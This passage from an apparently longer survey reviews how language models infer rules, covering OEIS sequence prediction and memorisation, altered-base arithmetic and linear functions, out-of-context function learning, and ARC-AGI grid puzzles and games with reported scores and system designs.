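Ganeshan's test did show the models the terms. It used 60 OEIS sequences, grouped by how the recurrence learner described earlier had done on them. In the first group, the learner had found a recurrence and kept it. In the second, it had replaced its first recurrence with another. In the third, a recurrence had fitted the first few terms, but none fitted the full list.

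Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each received the first 20 terms of every sequence. They had to predict the next three terms, give a formula or state that they had found none, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and report whether they recognised the sequence. Accuracy depended only on the three predicted terms, so the test measured direct prediction.

These are the results for the first group, where a simple recurrence exists:

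| Model | Correct overall | Correct if recognised | Correct if not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 20 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

All five of Llama's correct answers were on the six sequences it recognised. The sample is tiny, but this result is unlikely to be due to chance, as it would occur only about once in 2,600 times if recognition made no difference. Claude's difference is much weaker evidence, since a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in three. GPT-4o did slightly better on sequences it did not recognise.

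Ganeshan concludes that OEIS benchmarks measure memorisation to a substantial degree. That seems right for Llama, although famous sequences may also have simpler rules, which would make them easier to continue without memorisation. The evidence is weak for the other two models. Claude continued four of seven unfamiliar sequences correctly, which suggests that it can sometimes infer a rule. The study also relies on the models to report which sequences they recognise, and a model may have seen a sequence in training without being able to report it.

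The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and did so more often when a simple recurrence existed. Llama was wrong with a confidence of 4 or 5 on 13 of 20 sequences in the first group and 4 of 19 in the third. GPT-4o's count fell from 9 of 20 to 1 of 20, and Claude's from 3 of 17 to 2 of 17.

Ganeshan attributes these errors to recall, arguing that models are confident on easy sequences because they are retrieving them. Llama's results don't fit this explanation. It got 15 of the 20 sequences wrong and reported recognising only one of those 15, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it did not report recognising. Perhaps a sequence that grows in an orderly way looks as if it must have a simple rule, which makes a model confident even when it has the wrong one.

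The models mostly didn't invent formulas for the third group, though Ganeshan had predicted before the test that they would. Claude reported finding no formula for 11 of 17 sequences, GPT-4o for 19 of 20 and Llama for 17 of 19. This was a sensible response, but it doesn't mean the sequences have no rule, since every OEIS entry has a definition and the learner can express only recurrences.

The test used only 60 sequences, and 12 of its 180 calls failed, so the results can't give a reliable success rate for any model. Ganeshan suggests that testers ask models whether they recognise each item, which would take almost no extra work and make the results of larger tests easier to interpret.

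### Later and earlier terms

Models are less likely to have memorized generated sequences, and asking about different positions makes the test harder to pass by guessing. Tsui (2025), in *NumSeqBench*, generated 2,121 questions about the next term, a later term or the term before the first one shown. For 7, 10, 13, 16, 19, the rule is to add 3, so the next term is 22, the twentieth is 64 and the one before the first is 4.

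In tests of models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 89.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 88.0% and Llama 3.1 405B 85.1%. Many models did well on the next term but much worse on later and earlier ones, and some became far less accurate when asked for the previous term. GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3.1 models were among the most consistent.

Tsui suggests that training is partly responsible, because language models learn by predicting what comes next and get little practice at working backwards. A model that has the right rule can also give a wrong answer if it miscounts positions or makes an arithmetic mistake.

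Some questions use increasing but random numbers, and the correct response is to give no answer. Models that were good at continuing sequences were not always good at declining to answer these. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 78.4% on the ordinary questions, but scored 0.42 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of random sequences it declined to answer with how often it was right when it declined. These questions are somewhat unfair, since any five numbers fit some rule. The models had to judge that no rule was simple enough to be worth proposing.

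### The shortest program that prints a sequence

In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), Yoran, Zheng and colleagues showed models a whole sequence and asked for the shortest program that prints it. No terms are held out, so a lookup table is a correct answer. But it is a long one, so the program's length distinguishes a rule from a list.

One example has 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which take 592 bits to store directly. The first few have no pattern, and listing them takes 181 bits. The next part goes up in threes from 110 to 173, and the command that produces it takes only 24 bits. A few more commands produce the remaining parts and join everything, bringing the whole program to 320 bits. Gzip, a standard compression program, works by shortening repeated pieces, which doesn't help with runs like these, so its output is longer than the original.

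Yoran and colleagues generated number sequences from random programs and asked models to write programs that reproduce them. GPT-4o's programs reproduced 44.7% of the sequences, and Llama 3.1 405B's reproduced 33.3%. A program that printed the whole sequence would have been right every time, so the models often lost accuracy by attempting shorter programs. Many errors were slips in execution, such as repeating a number too many times.

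Even the correct programs compressed the sequences poorly. GPT-4o's programs, after being compressed with gzip, were on average 1.65 times as long as the gzipped sequences. This comparison is slightly unfair to the programs, because gzip is not designed for short Python programs.

GPT-4o seemed to do better on some real data, getting 83.8% of one type of audio sequence correct. But when Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs for audio, text and DNA, more than 95% repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% for the generated sequences. The models used simple patterns when they could find them and otherwise copied the input.

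Training helped only with the kind of data the model had trained on. After training on a million generated examples, a model with 8 billion parameters reproduced 92.5% of new generated sequences but almost none of the sequences from real audio, text and DNA.

### Results from 2026

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tested twelve language models, some of them from 2026, on sequences that mix numbers with words and general knowledge. One example is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, which follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise. The models had to continue the sequences, without writing a program.

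Recall is a legitimate part of this test. A model needs to know some geography to continue the list of countries, just as it needs to know what a prime is to recognise a rule about primes. The hard part is working out which knowledge to use and how to use it.

Hernández-Orallo uses a small language model with 14 billion parameters to measure how hard a rule is to find. The rule is a short description in words, and the lower the probability the model gives it after the first terms, the more bits it adds to the difficulty. The measure then adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model needs to carry out the rule. A description with a probability of 1 in 2^40 that takes 1,024 tokens to carry out has a difficulty of 40 + 10 = 50 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time a systematic search would need.

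The method also excludes ambiguous items. For example, the sequence a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c if the nth letter appears n times, or with d if every letter after a appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so a fair test has to show more letters.

Success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of -0.79. The method also produced verified items about 190 bits beyond the level of the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A much weaker model can therefore help make sequences that have a definite rule but that a leading model of 2026 can't continue. The 190-bit margin is less certain, because the small model may have missed a shorter description that would make an item easier than rated. The test also mixes numbers with other material, so its results don't show how often these models would write a correct program for an ordinary number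 sequence.

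## How well do models find arithmetic rules?

Suppose a model is given the example 25 + 36 = 62. The rule could be addition in base 9, where five and six make one nine with two left over, so the last digit is 2 and one carries. It could also be ordinary addition plus one, since 25 + 36 is normally 61. A second example, 14 + 23 = 37, rules out ordinary addition plus one, which would give 38. It fits base 9, which gives the same answer as ordinary addition when nothing carries.

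Both sums still fit a third rule, which adds one to the ordinary answer whenever the last digits add up to nine or more. For two-digit numbers, this rule agrees with base 9 unless the left column carries. For 52 + 63, base 9 gives 125 and the third rule gives 115.

Altered arithmetic is a good test because models have seen so much ordinary arithmetic. A model that uses ordinary addition instead of the new rule will answer 61 for 25 + 36, so the tester can tell this mistake from a failed attempt at the new rule.

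Language models can find it harder to learn a new meaning for a familiar symbol than to learn what a new symbol means. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, so that + might mean multiplication. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, answered 28.8% of new questions correctly after eight examples, and only 44.5% after 512. When letters replaced the operators, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4, it answered 96.4% correctly after eight examples.

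### When the base is stated

Early tests gave the model the rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Accuracy was much lower outside base 10, and in some cases dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Each model was also asked for the next whole number after a given one, to check that it had understood the instruction. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instruction doesn't explain most of its errors.

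All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, so familiarity seems to matter more than closeness. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

### Letting Python do the sums

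These tests can't show whether a model could have found the base itself. SolverLearner, the method from Cheng and colleagues described earlier, tests this by having the model write the function and Python do the arithmetic. In this test, the model saw eight examples.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with asking for the answer after giving the model either the base or the eight sums. They used Wu and colleagues' sums, which were chosen to have different results in different bases, so a model couldn't score well by always using base 10. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

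| Model | Method | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Base stated | 33.0 | 11.7 | 100 | 6.6 | 29.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples, direct answer | 12.0 | 2.7 | 90.5 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | SolverLearner | 57.1 | 46.2 | 100 | 9.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | Base stated | 60.0 | 69.7 | 99.9 | 55.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4 | Examples, direct answer | 25.5 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
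| GPT-4 | SolverLearner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Base stated | 71.0 | 18.5 | 99.6 | 33.4 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Examples, direct answer | 26.9 | 8.3 | 65.9 | 10.5 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SolverLearner | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 100 |

GPT-4 found the base every time but made many mistakes when it did the sums itself, even when told the base. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models are better at finding rules than at applying them. They also gave GPT-3.5 a correct program and asked it to work out the program's outputs. In base 9, it got 19.6% right, while Python got them all right.

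Telling GPT-4 that the base was unknown also seems to have lowered its accuracy. On ordinary base-10 addition, it scored 99.9% with the base stated and 54.5% with only the examples.

The other two models found rules less reliably. Claude 3 Sonnet's programs got nothing right in bases 8 and 9, although its direct answers from the same kind of examples were sometimes correct. SolverLearner replaces the arithmetic with a programming step, so the model may have found the base but written faulty code.

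The prompt also leaves only the base to find, which makes the search very short. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that without such a hint, the number of possible rules would be overwhelming.

### Stating a rule and using it

A model can also state a rule and fail to use it. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, tested four models on 40 functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, with a and b chosen from the whole numbers between -20 and 20. For each question, the model saw five examples. For f(x) = 20x - 13, these might include:

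```
 4  ->  67
 9  -> 167
15  ->   ?
```

Two examples are enough to find the function. The input rises by 5 and the output by 100, so a is 20 and b is 67 - 80 = -13. The missing output is 287.

GPT-4-turbo predicted the output correctly 30% of the time when it worked directly from the examples, and 96% of the time when it was given the function. But it could usually work out the function itself. Across the test, its guesses for a and b had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 with the true values, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. So it had most of the information it needed to answer correctly, but didn't use that information unless the rule was written out first.

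Liu and colleagues therefore had each model write five possible functions, choose the best and apply it. This considerably improved results on these functions.

Whether GPT-3.5-turbo stated the right function was almost unrelated to whether it predicted the right output, with a correlation of 0.0013. It sometimes gave the right output after failing to state the function, and sometimes stated the function correctly but gave the wrong output. Liu and colleagues couldn't run the same comparison for GPT-4-turbo because it chose the right function too consistently.

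The result shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can state the rule. It doesn't show that the model has two kinds of understanding, because multiplying 20 by 15 without writing down any steps is also hard. A reasoning model would normally write out the function before answering, so the gap may be much smaller in newer models, but no one seems to have directly repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

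### Nine kinds of altered arithmetic

O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence on a newer model. They took calculations from school word problems and applied nine kinds of change, such as:

| Change | What becomes of 123 + 10 = 133 |
|---|---|
| Add a constant, such as 5, to the result | 138 |
| Make the result negative | -133 |
| Take the remainder after dividing by 11 | 1 |
| Reverse the digits of the numbers, add, then reverse the result | 223 |
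| Write the result in base 8 | 205 |

A generator picks the calculations and details such as the constant. The models predicted answers and did not write programs. Three of them scored as follows, in percentages:

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 81.7 |
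| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 | 71.4 |

Models score about 20% without examples because the altered answer is sometimes the same as the ordinary one. For instance, swapping + and × doesn't change the answer to 2 + 2.

One sentence stating the rule helped the two older models far more than 512 examples did. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, did slightly better with the examples than with the stated rule. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5 still got about one answer in eight wrong after seeing hundreds of examples of a fairly simple rule.

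With very few examples, many wrong answers followed a different rule that also fit the examples. O'Brien and colleagues had another model turn each explanation into a Python function, then checked whether the function reproduced all the examples and the model's answer. Counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by up to 59 percentage points with one example. With 16 or more examples it made almost no difference, so ambiguity can't explain the errors there.

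When GPT-5 answered wrongly after 512 examples, the same check showed that it had failed to find the rule rather than to apply it. These wrong answers followed from its own explanations 99.2% of the time, but none of the explanations gave the right rule.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that finding a rule is harder than applying it, while Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of rules. The next table gives Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on three rules, with 512 examples in both columns.

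| Change | Examples only | Examples and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | 30.7 | 99.6 |
| Reverse the digits | 24.9 | 85.3 |
| Write the result in another base | 36.0 | 43.6 |

Telling the models the rule helped a lot with the first two changes but only a little with the change of base. Converting to another base is hard even for a model that knows which base to use, and Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test included only changes of base. Cheng and colleagues also told their models what kind of rule to look for, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models had to work that out from the examples.

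O'Brien and colleagues say their base results match those of Wu and colleagues. The agreement is only loose, because in O'Brien and colleagues' task the numbers start in base 10 and only the result changes base. In both studies, though, models answered unreliably even when told which unfamiliar base to use. O'Brien and colleagues don't break GPT-5's score down by base, so it's unclear how much of this difficulty remains in newer models.

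Training on some altered rules did little to help with others. Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on eight of the nine altered rules and tested on the one left out. Its score rose by 31.3 percentage points on the rule that makes the result negative, but on most of the others it rose only slightly or fell.

### A shortcut for base 8

Some models don't seem to use the idea of a base. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) first taught six open models to add one to every sum by showing them examples such as 1 + 1 = 3. All six learned this, and Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples.

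Ye and colleagues then looked inside Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, for the source of the extra 1. They traced most of it to a few attention heads, components that pass information from one part of the text to another. The model computed the ordinary sum in its earlier layers, and these heads adjusted it near the end. When they replaced the outputs of six of the heads with their outputs from ordinary addition, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time.

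The same heads turned out to be involved in base 8, where a similar adjustment can work. A carry in the last column makes the written answer 2 higher than the ordinary one, and a carry in the next column adds another 20. The sum 76 + 76 = 174 therefore looks like ordinary addition plus 22. The model has to learn when to make each adjustment, and Gemma mostly didn't. Ye and colleagues gave it 32 examples before each question:

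| Total of the last digits | What base 8 requires | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | Leave the ordinary answer alone | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | Change both digits | 16 |
| 10 or more | Change only the last digit | 14 |

A test with few carries would overstate this model's ability in base 8. The study is recent, but it tested Gemma-2, a 2024 model, without letting it write out any steps, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

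### Thousands of examples

Extra examples can help rule out shortcuts, but models make limited use of them. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses 693 functions from introductory programming exercises, which cover more than arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote a generator for each function, and the generators produced 20,000 examples and ten test cases per function.

Yan and colleagues showed 15 models between 4 and 2,048 examples and asked them to give the output for a new input. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy, and most stayed below 40%. For most models, accuracy stopped rising by 256 examples, even when the prompt had room for more. These scores are somewhat inflated because they had removed every function on which five models all scored zero.

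One possible explanation is that models fail to find the useful examples in a long prompt. To test this, Yan and colleagues repeated the same 16 examples and compared the results with those from new examples. New examples helped more at first, but their advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. Yan and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant examples but get distracted when they have to combine too many. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples was wrong.

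They also tried SolverLearner with six models from 2024 on the 300 functions where they expected extra examples to help most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.7% with 16 examples and 60.3% with 1,024. Writing programs instead of answering directly raised some models' scores and lowered others. GPT-4's perfect scores on number bases therefore don't carry over to a broader range of functions. This is the closest experiment to a repeat of Cheng and colleagues' work, but it didn't include number bases or any model from 2025 or 2026.

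### Rules learned during training

The examples can also be in the fine-tuning data instead of the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name. Each training text about a single function gave one input and its output. For one function, the input 19 gave 6. That fits division by 3, rounded down, but also subtraction of 13, so the model had to combine several texts to find the rule.

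After training GPT-3.5, the researchers asked it what each function did, without showing it any examples. It could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, including some with unusual constants, such as x + 883. It could also find the input that produced a given output, although it had been trained only to compute outputs from inputs. It had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

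The names may have helped by giving the model something to attach each rule to. In a harder version without names, the training data mixed two functions, and each text gave three input-output pairs from one of them. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list, it did better than chance but was usually wrong.

GPT-3.5 learned the named functions less well from examples in the prompt than from training, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. The comparison is not quite fair, since training used about 5,000 examples per function and the researchers did not try to find the best prompt or let the model reason in writing before it answered.

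They did not train GPT-4 on the named functions because of the cost, and later work has studied other questions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one such study, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risky. This extends the idea from functions to behaviour, but it doesn't show whether newer models are any better at writing down an arithmetic rule they learned in training.

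## How well do models find the rule behind a change in a grid?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original collection of grid puzzles from 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games in March 2026. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the yearly competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

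Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, usually two to five, and one or more held-out inputs. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver may submit two output grids for each held-out input, and one of them must match the correct grid exactly. If a puzzle has two held-out inputs, each is worth half a mark.

Exact matching is strict. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that the median input grid in ARC-AGI-2's public test set has 361 cells. A solver with 99% accuracy per cell and independent errors would get every cell of such a grid right less than 3% of the time. In about 30% of the pairs, the output has different dimensions from the input, so the solver also has to infer the output's dimensions.

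ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public test puzzles and 240 hidden ones. Half of the hidden puzzles are "semi-private". ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models, so they pass through other companies' servers. Scores on the semi-private puzzles also determine the public standings during the competition, while scores on the private half decide the winners, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains. Entrants therefore can't use the leaderboard to tune their systems to the private puzzles.

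Scores on the public puzzles are weaker evidence because the answers are public too. In April 2026 the company Noemon reported 92.5% on public training puzzles with a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Competition entrants took another eight months to reach a similar score on hidden puzzles.

### One picture, three rules

A very small puzzle can already be ambiguous. Suppose the only demonstration moves a green cell (3) from the top right to the top left:

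```
input      output
0 0 3      3 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0
```

The rule could be a left-right flip, a quarter turn anticlockwise or a shift to the left edge. In Python, the three rules are:

```
def flip(g):   return [row[::-1] for row in g]
def turn(g):   return [list(col) for col in zip(*g)][::-1]
def shift(g):  return [sorted(row, key=lambda c: c == 0) for row in g]
```

All three programs are consistent with the demonstration. A second one, with the green cell at the bottom centre, tells them apart:

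```
input      flip       turn       shift
0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 3      0 0 0
0 3 0      0 3 0      0 0 0      3 0 0
```

Only four of the nine positions would distinguish all three rules: the top left, top centre, middle left and bottom centre. All three rules give the same result for a cell in the top right, and two of them give the same result in each of the other four positions. For instance, a cell in the centre stays where it is under both the flip and the turn.

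If the second demonstration leaves the green cell at the bottom centre, rules other than the flip still fit, as with number sequences. One such rule moves any corner cell to the top left and leaves all other cells in place. Few people would think of that rule first, and ARC depends on solvers having a similar sense of which rules are natural.

### Grids as text

The usual way to show a grid to a language model is to write each cell as a digit and each row as a line. The model then reads the lines as one long sequence, which changes which cells are close together:

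```
grid           sequence
0 0 4 0 0
0 0 4 0 0      0 0 4 0 0 / 0 0 4 0 0 / 0 0 4 0 0
0 0 4 0 0
```

The three yellow cells (4) form a vertical line in the grid, but in the sequence four zeros and a line break separate each 4 from the next. If the grid were 30 cells wide, 29 other cells would separate them. The cells of a horizontal line stay next to each other in the sequence. Turning a puzzle on its side leaves the rule just as simple but can make the text much harder to interpret.

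Spaces between digits can also matter, because many models read text in chunks of several characters. A model might split 00400 into 004 and 00, which hides the boundaries between cells. Putting a space between the digits usually prevents this.

One-dimensional ARC uses grids with a single row, like the rows of moving cells from Reasoning Gym shown earlier. In the row 0 0 4 4 4 0 0, cells that touch in the picture also touch in the text. If a model can shift cells along a row but fails when the same rule moves them down a column, the text layout is probably the problem. Using a single row also removes a lot of what makes ARC interesting, because a row has no enclosed areas and no shapes except line segments, and a left-right flip has the same effect as a half turn.

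Writing a program avoids part of the difficulty. In Python the cell below grid[r][c] is grid[r+1][c], however wide the grid is, so the model doesn't have to count through the text to fill in the output. The model still has to notice the pattern before it can write the program, although a coding agent can print a column or list the coloured shapes to help.

Other remedies change the model's input, as Greenblatt did by adding images of the puzzles. The system that won in 2025 follows a design that compares flipped and turned copies of a puzzle and prefers answers the model rates as likely in several of them. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network with a three-dimensional position code, so that the network doesn't have to work out each cell's place from the order of the text. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, dropped the text altogether. They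 placed each grid on a larger canvas and treated the puzzle as turning one image into another. Their method solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1, though neither their network nor Vakde's writes a program.

### Scores on hidden puzzles

The competition and the tests of commercial models have different limits, so it helps to follow their scores separately. Competition entries run on a fixed computer without internet access, which rules out the leading commercial models because they run on their makers' servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts the competition's computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

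The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, which still used ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize (2024). ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. The consultancy IntuitionLabs notes that no system on the public leaderboards scored above 5% in early 2025. The team NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03%.

Systems without the competition's limits did better in late 2025. The table gives some scores on the semi-private puzzles. The first two come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with the total cost divided by 120. The third comes from ARC Prize (2025) and the fourth from Nguyen and Trinh.

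| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Pang: a growing library of Python programs | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| September 2025 | Berman: evolving instructions in English | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, an open model | 42.4% | $0.45 |

Eric Pang's system reused Python programs from earlier puzzles when working on new ones. It came within four points of the score of Berman's system, which wrote its rules in English, for about an eighth of the cost. Python was therefore a better choice for anyone on a budget, even though Berman had found some rules too awkward to code.

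IntuitionLabs lists two even higher results from December 2025: 54.0% for a refinement system that the startup Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro, and 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Commercial models and systems built on them were then scoring about twice as high as the best competition entry.

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, equivalent to 109.5 of 120. Four teams passed the competition's target of 85%. With only 120 puzzles, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so luck may have affected the order of the top teams, but it can't explain a rise of 67 points in one year.

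Comparing models with people is less exact. In the paid sessions described earlier, 62% of attempts at a test grid were correct. ARC Prize later dropped the puzzles that too few people had solved, so the figure for the final set may be higher. Even so, a score of 91% is probably higher than an average member of the public would get under time pressure.

### Twelve hours on four GPUs

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. Two other systems from 2026 are better documented, and both use programs to check their answers.

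Nguyen and Trinh worked with open models that could fit on the competition's computer, which has four Nvidia L4 GPUs and may run for at most twelve hours. One run has to cover all 240 hidden puzzles, or about 340 held-out inputs. On this hardware, Qwen3.8-27B produces about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in twelve hours and 62,000 for each input. The model usually writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it has time for only one long attempt at each input.

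Nguyen and Trinh therefore planned the run as follows:

1. Start a long attempt at every input before making a second attempt at any of them.
2. Cut off the reasoning at a fixed length and make the model answer.
3. After each answer, ask the model for a Python program and run it on the demonstrations.
4. If the program reproduces them, use its output for the held-out input as a second answer.

Answers from programs that passed the check were usually right, but those the model gave after a cut-off rarely were. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, slightly above what ARC Prize had measured for the same model with no time limit. Most of the gain came from the new procedure, and some came from training the model on 1,036 of its own successful solutions.

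Their best result came from another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It is a mixture of experts: each layer contains hundreds of small networks, or experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. All the experts take up memory, which the model also uses to keep track of the puzzles it is working on. Nguyen and Trinh cut the number of experts per layer from 512 to 296. They chose which to keep partly by how often the model used them on ARC training puzzles, and kept some specifically because the model needed them to write programs. Together with a more compact storage format, this let the computer hold 3.6 times as many tokens at once and work on more puzzles in parallel. With a tool for checking programs, the model scored 56.67%.

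Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from the same model and reached 87.22% with a two-stage system. First, several coding agents work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, where each writes and tests transformation programs. Then a refiner inspects the agents' solutions and revises their proposed output grids.

Keeping the agents apart helps because an agent that sees another's program may copy its mistake. When two agents independently produce the same grid, their agreement is some evidence that the grid is right.

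Much of Frieder's other work aimed to make the model small and fast enough. The system removes some experts and stores the rest at three bits per number, and further training helps the compressed model imitate the original. A smaller model drafts the next few tokens for the large one to check, which is faster than having the large model produce them one at a time. Some submissions also used weights from reinforcement learning.

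Frieder's system scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles, and Nguyen and Trinh's scored 56.67%. Both started from the same model and had the same four GPUs and time limit, so the gap of about 30 points came from what the teams built around the model and how they compressed and trained it. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the performance. The two systems differ in too many ways to show how much the separate agents or the refiner contributed.

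ARC marks only the submitted grids, so the 87.22% is also not the share of puzzles for which the system found a correct program. The refiner can change a grid after a program has produced it. Even when a program's output is submitted unchanged, one or two held-out inputs test the program much less thoroughly than the ten or more that a generator could supply.

Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules to train NVARC's model, which outputs grids directly. They checked each rule on a fixed set of grids to make sure it behaved differently from the others. Training on 1,920 real puzzle records raised the model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but adding the generated puzzles brought no improvement. Small gains would have been hard to detect because scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The generated puzzles also differed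 from the real ones. For example, they always had six colours, and the output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public test set.

### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3 provides no demonstrations. The agent plays a simple game on a coloured grid without instructions or a stated goal, so it has to learn by acting. People find the games easy and even fun, according to ARC Prize (2026).

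This is still program induction if each action counts as a demonstration. The input is the grid before the action and the action itself, and the output is the grid afterwards. The rule to infer is the game's mechanism, which could be written as a function step(grid, action) that returns the next grid.

The agent also chooses its own inputs. Suppose it presses "right" and a red block moves one cell and ends up against a wall. The block may move one cell per press, or it may slide until something stops it. Pressing "right" again wouldn't show which, but pressing "left" with open floor ahead would. Unlike Chan and Cotterell's learner, the agent can't ask about any input it likes, because it first has to bring the game into the right position. It also has to limit its actions, since the score depends on how many it uses compared with people.

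Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that writes the mechanism down as Python code. In outline, it works like this:

```
repeat:
    record what each action did to the grid
    write or revise a program that predicts these changes
    run it on everything recorded so far, and fix any errors
    simplify the program
    use it to plan a series of actions
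    carry out the plan in the real game
```

The third step is the consistency check from ordinary program induction, with the agent's whole history as the demonstrations. The fourth is a practical substitute for minimum description length. Rodionov's agent looks for simpler code that does the same job, because a program full of special cases might reproduce the history perfectly and still fail on the next level.

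Planning inside the program saves actions. The agent can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game without lowering its score, then play only the ones that worked. If the copy is wrong, the plan may fail in the real game, but the agent can use the failure as a new example to correct the copy.

Several teams built systems of this kind in 2026. The table shows the public-game results they reported to ARC Prize.

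| System | Date | How it models the game | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | July | Can hand a program of the game to a builder, which tries to refute it | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | July | Rules must reproduce the recorded history before the agent acts on them | 99.9% | $654 |
| Rodionov's agent | July | Python program, checked and used for planning | 99.0% | $400 |
| NOOA | July | Reusable Python functions and a memory | 85.1% | $332 |
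| OPINE-World | July | One agent plays while another rewrites and tests a game engine | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam | May | Six agents share one program of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| Polyphony Agent | July | Python files for the game's state, its changes and the plan | 19.8% | $115 |

Systems that write the game as a program score anywhere from 19.8% to 100%, so this approach alone doesn't ensure a high score. The differences in the table can't be attributed to the methods alone, because the teams also used different language models and spent very different amounts.

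The choice of model can greatly affect the score. NOOA, the system described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), scored 50.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper also compares NOOA with DreamTeam, an earlier project that used six specialised agents, 1,821 lines of instructions for them and a 4,690-line engine for checking the program against past events. NOOA instead uses one agent, a general framework and 50 lines of task-specific instructions.

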